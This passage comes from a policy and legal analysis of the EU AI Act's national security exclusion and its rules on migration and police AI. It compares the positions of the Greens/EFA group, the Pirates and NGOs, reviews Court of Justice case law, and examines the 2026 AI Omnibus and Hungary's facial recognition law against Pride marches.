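| The Left | 4 | 21 | 4 | 8 |
| All members | 523 | 46 | 49 | 87 |

About 91 per cent of the Greens/EFA members who took part supported the Act, compared with 85 per cent across the whole Parliament. Since the group had only four Pirates, at least two of its six votes against came from members of other parties. The totals do not show why members voted as they did. The Act would still have passed, by 465 votes to 104, if all 58 Greens/EFA members who supported it had voted against it.

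### The NGOs' verdict

The most severe NGO criticism came from #ProtectNotSurveil, a coalition founded in February 2023 to campaign on how the Act treats migrants and racialised people. Its members include EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, PICUM, Statewatch and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which works on the legal rights of civil society. *A dangerous precedent* (2024), the coalition's response to the March vote, accused lawmakers of creating a "parallel legal framework" for police, migration and national security authorities.

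Three weeks later, a broader group of organisations reviewed the Act demand by demand in AlgorithmWatch's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024). EDRi, Access Now, ECNL and AlgorithmWatch contributed to both texts, so the second does not independently confirm the first. But it is more precise and acknowledges more of what the NGOs had won.

The accounts differ most clearly on national security. According to the #ProtectNotSurveil coalition, governments can exempt themselves for "any activity they deem relevant", including in migration and policing. This omits the Act's requirement that national security be the exclusive purpose. The joint analysis published by AlgorithmWatch includes that limit, using the word "solely". The analysis accepts that national security can justify exceptions from the Act, but only case by case and in line with the EU Charter of Fundamental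 Rights. It also raises the concern that there are no clear national procedures for checking whether a government's claim is genuine.

Ella Jakubowska of EDRi put the same objection more bluntly, telling Computer Weekly that the exclusion was a "get-out-of-jail-free card to ignore the entire law". ECNL warned in its own assessment, which the magazine summarises, that governments could invoke national security to introduce systems that the Act otherwise bans, such as mass biometric surveillance.

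The NGOs say they persuaded lawmakers to make public authorities register the high-risk systems they use, whereas the original draft covered only providers. The database's closed section then took the police and migration entries out of public view. The #ProtectNotSurveil coalition said this would make it "impossible" for affected people and journalists to know where authorities deploy such systems. That is too strong, because leaks, court cases and freedom of information requests can still reveal some systems that the public part of the database does not show.

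In their joint analysis, the NGOs also noted that companies selling to police and migration authorities can decide that their product is not high-risk without registering their reasons. The NGOs feared this would encourage the unregulated purchase of surveillance systems.

The NGOs' main complaint about migration was that lawmakers had refused to ban risk profiling, forecasts that facilitate pushbacks, and emotion recognition at borders. They also criticised gaps in the high-risk list. The coalition said the list left out "biometric identification systems", which is wrong as a general statement, because point 7 of Annex III covers identifying people in migration control. The joint analysis narrowed the complaint to non-remote identification, such as fingerprint scanners. The narrower claim is still debatable where border authorities use a scanner to identify someone, but it is more accurate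 for police checks unrelated to migration control. Both texts are right that the list omits forecasting.

Caterina Rodelli of Access Now told Computer Weekly that authorities would use these powers first on racialised people and then, most likely, on "human rights defenders, journalists and political opponents". This was a prediction, and she did not cite a case in which it had already happened under the Act.

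### Where the three positions differ

The table sets the statements from March and April 2024, and the Pirates' from February, beside what Lagodinsky had proposed two years earlier.

| | Lagodinsky, 2022 | Greens/EFA, 2024 | Pirates, 2024 | NGOs, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National security exclusion | No amendment to Article 2 mentions it | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Too broad; exceptions should be case by case |
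| Risk profiling of migrants | Ban | High-risk status of migration AI is a safeguard | Not mentioned | Should be banned |
| Lie detectors at borders | Ban | Same | Criticised in general terms | Should be banned |
| Closed section of the EU database | Authorities register all their AI systems | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Prevents public scrutiny |
| EU migration databases | One year to comply | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | 2030 is too late |
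| Live facial recognition by police | Ban without exceptions | Protections could be stronger | Main reason to vote against | Should be banned |

The group's negotiator and the NGOs had therefore wanted much the same thing on migration in 2022. By 2024 the group was judging whether the whole Act was better than no Act, while the coalition was judging what it did for migrants. The group's members cared about rules for large AI models and the bans they had won, and the coalition acknowledged that the Act "takes positive steps in other areas". The two judgements are compatible. In its press release, the group briefly acknowledged how much it had given up on facial recognition, but not on migration.

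### The AI Omnibus

The Omnibus gave Parliament a chance to revisit the exemptions in 2026. Van Sparrentak was again one of the group's negotiators. Markéta Gregorová, of the Czech Pirate Party, held the civil liberties committee role that Lagodinsky had held for the original Act.

After twelve hours of talks broke down in late April, both blamed the European People's Party (EPP), the largest centre-right group. In Greens/EFA's *EPP stalls AI Omnibus negotiations with far right* (2026), van Sparrentak accused the EPP of risking "regulatory chaos" for the sake of technology lobbyists and a few German companies. Gregorová said she had come to the talks to agree a ban on "nudifiers", which generate fake nude images of real people, but that the EPP wanted to exempt companies from the rules. Neither mentioned national security, police or migration.

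Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. The lead committees approved it on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026). Before the final vote, Greens/EFA and The Left complained that the EU had "yielded to blackmail" and had no need to reopen the Act, according to Pisonero Hernández's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. Both groups welcomed the ban on nudifiers.

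HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* records that on 16 June 35 Greens/EFA members voted for the Omnibus, two voted against and nine abstained. In The Left, 31 of the 41 members who took part voted against. Greens/EFA was less united than in 2024, but the totals do not show whether the security exemptions contributed to this.

In its public statements on the Omnibus, the group did not try to reopen those exemptions. This may have been tactical, because the group opposed reopening the Act at all and would have found it awkward to demand its own changes, and Parliament had moved to the right since 2024. Still, most of its members supported a package that gave police and border authorities more time to acquire systems that qualify for the grace period.

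## Whether the objections hold in law and in practice

EU case law supports much of the NGOs' objection to the national security exclusion, although a court would more likely read the clause narrowly than strike it down. On the migration rules, the NGOs are right about forecasting and secrecy but understate the protection that other laws give migrants. The most serious known case, a Hungarian law that let police use facial recognition against people at Pride marches, did not depend on the national security exclusion.

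### National security and the Court of Justice

ECNL commissioned a legal opinion in 2022, when the Council had drafted the exclusion but not yet adopted its position. The resulting *Opinion on the implications of the exclusion from new binding European instruments* (Korff, 2022) relied on rulings by the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. One concerned the booking records that airlines pass to police. The Court did not allow self-learning software to set the criteria for flagging passengers, partly because people who cannot find out why a program flagged them cannot properly challenge the result.

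Korff, an emeritus professor of international law, concluded that no authority may use unexplainable AI for decisions that significantly affect people's rights. His conclusion goes further than the ruling, which interpreted a single directive, but the Court's reasoning about legal remedies is not specific to air travel.

Korff answers the governments' argument from Article 4(2) of the EU Treaty more cautiously. A government may, for national security, impose obligations on a body subject to EU rules, such as a private company or Frontex, the EU's border agency. He argues that those obligations must comply with the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, and that the Court can check whether they do. ECNL took this to mean that there "cannot be a blanket national security exemption" in the Act.

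Korff also saw no justification for excluding military AI and wanted it to meet the same requirements as high-risk systems. His summary cites no ruling that would require this, so his position is better understood as a policy proposal.

In a December 2024 article for Verfassungsblog, Plixavra Vogiatzoglou compares the Act's final national security exemption with *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 ruling on French and Belgian laws that made telecoms companies keep data about their customers' communications. The Court held that a national security measure falls outside EU law only if the state carries it out alone. If a government makes a company process data, EU law applies. Article 2(3) of the AI Act, by contrast, excludes national security uses "regardless of the type of entity" involved. Vogiatzoglou concludes that the clause "arguably" contradicts the case law, which she regards as primary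 EU law and therefore superior to the Act.

The two texts conflict, but that may not make the clause invalid. The 2020 case was about the scope of a directive that already regulated telecoms companies, and the Court refused to let governments exempt those companies by citing national security. In the AI Act, the EU's own legislators chose the limit, and EU law does not generally oblige them to regulate everything they could. *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability*, by Prabu and Wisniak (2026) of ECNL, also treats it as an open question whether rulings about electronic communications extend to AI.

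The case law is therefore more likely to affect how courts interpret the clause. *AI at the Borders* (Ibsais, 2025) supports a strict reading by citing *Johnston* (1986), a case about women in Northern Ireland's police. The Court held that exceptions to an individual right must be no wider than necessary and that people must be able to challenge them before a judge.

### What counts as national security

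The Act does not define national security, but the Court did in *La Quadrature du Net*, describing it as protecting the state's essential functions and society's fundamental interests against activities that could seriously destabilise the country, such as terrorism. Ordinary crime and irregular migration do not meet that standard, so a government that used the exclusion for routine border checks would probably lose in court.

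Terrorism is a harder case because, as Prabu and Wisniak point out, the Court uses it as its main example of a national security threat, so governments can present almost any counterterrorism programme as national security. In *SpaceNet* (2022), the Court added that a state may order companies to retain everyone's data for a limited time only if the threat is "genuine and present or foreseeable" and supported by concrete circumstances.

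Vogiatzoglou notes that EU law defines national security and public security in similar terms, and that the difference lies mainly in how serious and immediate the threat is. That test works for an emergency measure but not very well for a product, because a company has to know whether the Act covers its software before selling it, when nobody can say how serious future threats will be.

### The laws that still apply

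Vogiatzoglou doubts that companies would often profit from making a separate version for intelligence services, so the word "exclusively" gives them a commercial reason to comply. She suggests that the clause may serve "more as a power play" than as something governments use. This seems plausible for general-purpose products such as face-matching software. It is less convincing for suppliers that specialise in selling to secret services, and she cites the Pegasus spyware scandal as a bad precedent for how governments invoke national security.

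Data protection law also limits the exclusion. It has its own national security exemption, but the Court has confined that to purely governmental activity. If an intelligence service analyses data that an internet provider or a police force collected, data protection law and the Charter apply. The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds every EU member state, has no exclusion for national security.

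However, none of these laws imposes the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as technical documentation and a conformity assessment before sale. They may prohibit a particular use without ensuring that anyone has tested the software.

Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, told Maggiore and colleagues that the exemptions would make little difference in practice. He argued that an exception in the Act does not authorise anything by itself, because national constitutions and other laws still protect fundamental rights. He is right about the law, since an intelligence service outside the Act's scope still needs a legal basis for what it does.

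Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches the legal and ethical aspects of AI at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, replied in the same article that oversight usually "only kicks in after the violation has taken place". She added that AI in the public sector often affects vulnerable people who are in no position to complain or do not trust the authorities to take a complaint seriously. Much of the Act is meant to prevent harm before a system goes into use, and the exclusion removes that part.

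### Is the list of migration systems incomplete?

Legal scholars Niovi Vavoula (*Regulating AI at Europe’s Borders*) and Evelien Brouwer (*EU’s AI Act and Migration Control. Shortcomings in Safeguarding Fundamental Rights*), both writing in Verfassungsblog in December 2024, agree with the NGOs that the high-risk list should include migration forecasting. Vavoula accepts that forecasts can help authorities prepare enough beds for new arrivals, but warns that governments can also use them to organise pushbacks or to pay neighbouring countries to stop people from leaving.

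Migration forecasting is already in use. According to Brouwer, the EU's asylum agency applied machine learning to data on conflicts and other disruptive events to work out why people flee. Frontex has explored similar tools. Neither scholar documents a case in which a forecast led to pushbacks, so that part of the objection remains unconfirmed.

Some of the other alleged gaps are smaller than they look. The NGOs wanted border surveillance on the high-risk list, and Vavoula reads the entry on "detecting" people as covering autonomous surveillance towers. Brouwer says dialect recognition is missing, but she also says the entry on asylum applications covers language tools that test whether a claim is reliable. Ibsais notes that Germany uses dialect software in asylum procedures, which would be high-risk on Brouwer's second reading. Software that matches refugees with host countries does seem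 to be missing, but the Commission can add uses to the list without a new law.

Lie detectors are on the list, but Vavoula thinks the Act should have banned them because there is no reliable link between facial expressions and emotions. The best-known example is iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded research pilot in which an animated border guard interviewed travellers and software scored their "micro-movements" for signs of deception. Neither scholar reports that a border force routinely uses such a system.

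The high-risk list matters less if companies can opt their systems out of it. In an internal paper that Maggiore and colleagues obtained, Parliament's legal service criticised the "high level of subjectivity left to companies" in deciding whether a system is high-risk. Vavoula adds that Parliament had wanted providers to send their reasons for opting out to an authority. She also notes that even high-risk migration systems need only an internal check, and predicts that companies will treat most migration systems as not high-risk. Her prediction is probably too pessimistic for the most contentious tools, because systems that profile people cannot use the opt-out.

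Vavoula also fears that governments could use the exceptions for live facial recognition to scan migrants on a large scale, since many states treat irregular entry as a crime. But irregular entry is not among the 16 offences for which police may use the technology to find suspects. Her stronger example is that police may also use it to search for trafficking victims and people in danger, both of whom could be aboard almost any smuggler's boat.

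### Are people outside the EU unprotected?

Ibsais, a law student writing in the *Georgetown Journal of International Law*, argues that EU citizens can invoke the Act in court but refugees may not be able to. The Act does not make that distinction. It gives any "affected person" a right to an explanation, whatever their nationality, and allows anyone who suspects an infringement to complain to a market surveillance authority.

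Article 2(1) applies the Act to affected persons "located in the Union", so their location matters more than their citizenship. An asylum seeker in Greece is covered, but someone applying for a visa at an EU country's embassy in Nigeria may not be able to demand an explanation under the Act. The embassy would still have to follow the rules for deployers, and its software supplier would have to follow those for providers. Data protection law also applies to EU authorities when the person concerned lives outside the Union.

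Visa applicants can rely on the Charter too. In *R.N.N.S. and K.A.*, a 2020 case that Brouwer cites, the Court emphasised that people need to know the reasons for a visa refusal in order to challenge it. But to use their rights, applicants outside the EU have to find a lawyer in a country they have not been allowed to enter.

### ETIAS, VIS and the 2030 deadline

In their complaint about the large databases, the NGOs assume that the profiling uses AI. Vavoula writes of "AI-powered algorithms" for risk profiling in ETIAS, the screening system for visa-free travellers, and in the Visa Information System (VIS). Brouwer disagrees about ETIAS, which compares an applicant's details with risk indicators and requires a national official to examine any match by hand. She says this process did not involve AI in late 2024, although eu-LISA, the agency that runs the databases, has suggested using machine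 learning to find suspicious applications.

If Brouwer is right, the Act's definition of AI is a bigger problem than the deadline of 31 December 2030. Profiling with fixed, human-written rules can fall outside that definition, in which case the Act will not cover it even after the deadline. If eu-LISA adds machine learning before August 2027, the deadline will matter a great deal, because travellers will go without the Act's requirements on data quality and human oversight for more than three years. The airline ruling might still prevent the agency from using self-learning software to set the risk criteria, though the Court has not yet applied it to ETIAS.

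Vavoula's most specific concern is a statistics store that draws on several of the databases. She writes that it is likely to use AI and that data protection law does not apply to it because its data is anonymous. She fears that it could operate without any supervision until 2030. Even after that, the AI Act's high-risk rules may not apply, because the high-risk list covers systems that assess or identify individuals, and the store produces statistics about groups.

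### What supervisors can see

The NGOs are right that the closed section of the EU database keeps basic information from the public, but the data protection authorities and similar bodies that supervise police and migration AI can demand a system's technical documentation and training data, and sometimes its source code. The public part of the database does not include any of this material either. If a police or asylum authority built the system itself, Article 78 lets it keep the documentation on its premises, but it must give supervisors with security clearance immediate access.

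These powers work only if supervisors have the staff and the will to use them. Supervisors also have to ask for a company's reasons when it decides that its product is not high-risk. None of this applies to systems under the national security exclusion, which the Act's supervisors have no right to inspect.

Korff wanted independent experts to test such systems continuously and publish the results, so that outside scientists and the people affected could check them. The Act requires far less than this for police and border systems.

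Commercial interests, as well as the closed section, can keep information from the public. The Pirate MEP Patrick Breyer sued the EU's research agency for documents about iBorderCtrl. According to Brouwer, the Court accepted that the companies' commercial interests justified limited disclosure. A public register would not have given Breyer the information he wanted.

### Hungary's facial recognition law

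In March 2025, a month after the Act's bans took effect, Hungary's parliament gave police a basis for banning gatherings that depict homosexuality or transgender identity. Parliament also made it easier to punish people who attended anyway and allowed automated facial recognition for any petty offence, according to HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026). Six human rights organisations said the facial recognition clause was meant to scare people away from the Pride marches in Budapest and Pécs.

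Police banned the Budapest march that year. Czene (2026) reports in *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot* that it took place anyway, with 350,000 to 400,000 people by the organisers' estimate. Prabu and Wisniak write that Hungary "deployed" facial recognition against protesters, but they do not describe a case in which police identified a marcher with it. These accounts document the police power and the bans on the marches, but not the use of the technology on the crowd.

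Prabu and Wisniak say the Hungarian rules "may be a direct breach" of Article 5. If police match faces live in a public place, that is almost certainly right, because attending a banned march is not one of the 16 offences for which the Act allows a search for suspects. But if they compare recorded images with a database afterwards, the ban does not apply, and the duty to get authorisation for such searches does not start until December 2027.

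Hungary had not invoked national security when Prabu and Wisniak wrote, and it would have struggled to do so because a petty offence does not come close to seriously destabilising the country. The case is therefore good evidence that a government may test the Act's limits on facial recognition, but poor evidence about the national security exclusion.

ECNL and two other organisations urged the Commission to take Hungary to court over the AI Act. On 21 April 2026, in a different case, the Court of Justice ruled that a 2021 Hungarian law breached EU law by restricting young people's access to content depicting homosexuality. The ban on marches referred to that restriction, so prosecutors dropped their charges against Budapest's mayor, Gergely Karácsony, and the organiser of the Pécs march. Police allowed the 2026 march in Budapest.

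By then Hungary had a new government, but the law behind the ban was still in force. Szabolcs Hegyi, a lawyer at the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, told Czene that police could use it again under political pressure, especially since Hungary's supreme court had upheld the 2025 bans.

On 13 October 2026, Hungary's parliament approved a bill to remove the anti-LGBTQ provisions of the 2021 law (Lavers, 2026, *Hungarian lawmakers approve bill to remove anti-LGBTQ provisions from 'child protection' law*). As submitted by the government in September, the bill amended six laws, on matters such as advertising, media and education (Ancsy, 2026, *Benyújtotta a kormány a gyermekek jogainak és biztonságának megerősítését célzó törvényjavaslatot*), but not the laws on assembly and facial recognition. Unless parliament changed those laws separately, police can still use facial recognition for any petty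 offence.

The six organisations had asked parliament in June to restore the old facial recognition law and then consult the public on which offences are serious enough to justify the technology. The AI Act would allow this, since Article 5(5) lets member states adopt stricter rules on remote biometric identification.

These events fit van Brakel's argument better than Ekker's. National law created the power and the national supreme court upheld the bans on the marches, while the EU ruling came the following spring. People can also bring claims under the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), which Brouwer cites, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of a peaceful protester whom Moscow police had traced with facial recognition, but that ruling also came after the police had arrested him.

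### Other uses of AI in the name of security

Prabu and Wisniak collected further cases from France, Spain and Serbia. No government in these cases cites Article 2(3) to avoid the Act, but that is only weak reassurance, because a government that relies on the exclusion does not have to notify anyone.

| System | Documented use | Official justification | Would the exclusion cover it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
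| French intelligence algorithms, since 2015 | Search communications data for signs of terrorism | National security | Probably, if that is their only purpose |
| French passenger screening, since 2016 | Flags travellers by route or payment method | Detecting suspicious travellers | Not if police also use it against ordinary crime |
| Cameras at the 2024 Paris Olympics | Looked for "abnormal behavior" in crowds | Public security | No |
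| BOSCO, Spain, since 2017 | Decides who gets help with electricity bills | National security, as a reason to withhold its source code | No |
| Serbian welfare algorithm, since 2021 | Helps decide who receives benefits | National security, as a reason to withhold the algorithm | The Act does not apply, as Serbia is not in the EU |

The French intelligence algorithms come closest to what the NGOs fear. France has extended them to web searches and messaging apps, and a 2024 law authorised an experimental version to look for foreign interference. But EU law still applies to them. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court also ruled that France could use automated analysis of communications data only during a serious threat to national security and subject to review by a court or independent body.

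The Spanish case shows how far a government may stretch the term "national security". In 2018 Civio, a civil society organisation, asked for the source code of BOSCO, a program that only decides who qualifies for help with electricity bills. The government refused on national security grounds. Spain's Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2025, seven years after the request, and ordered the government to grant access. The dispute was about access to information rather than the AI Act, and BOSCO's fixed rules may be too simple to count as AI. Still, the case supports the NGOs' worry that governments will claim national security where it plainly does not apply.
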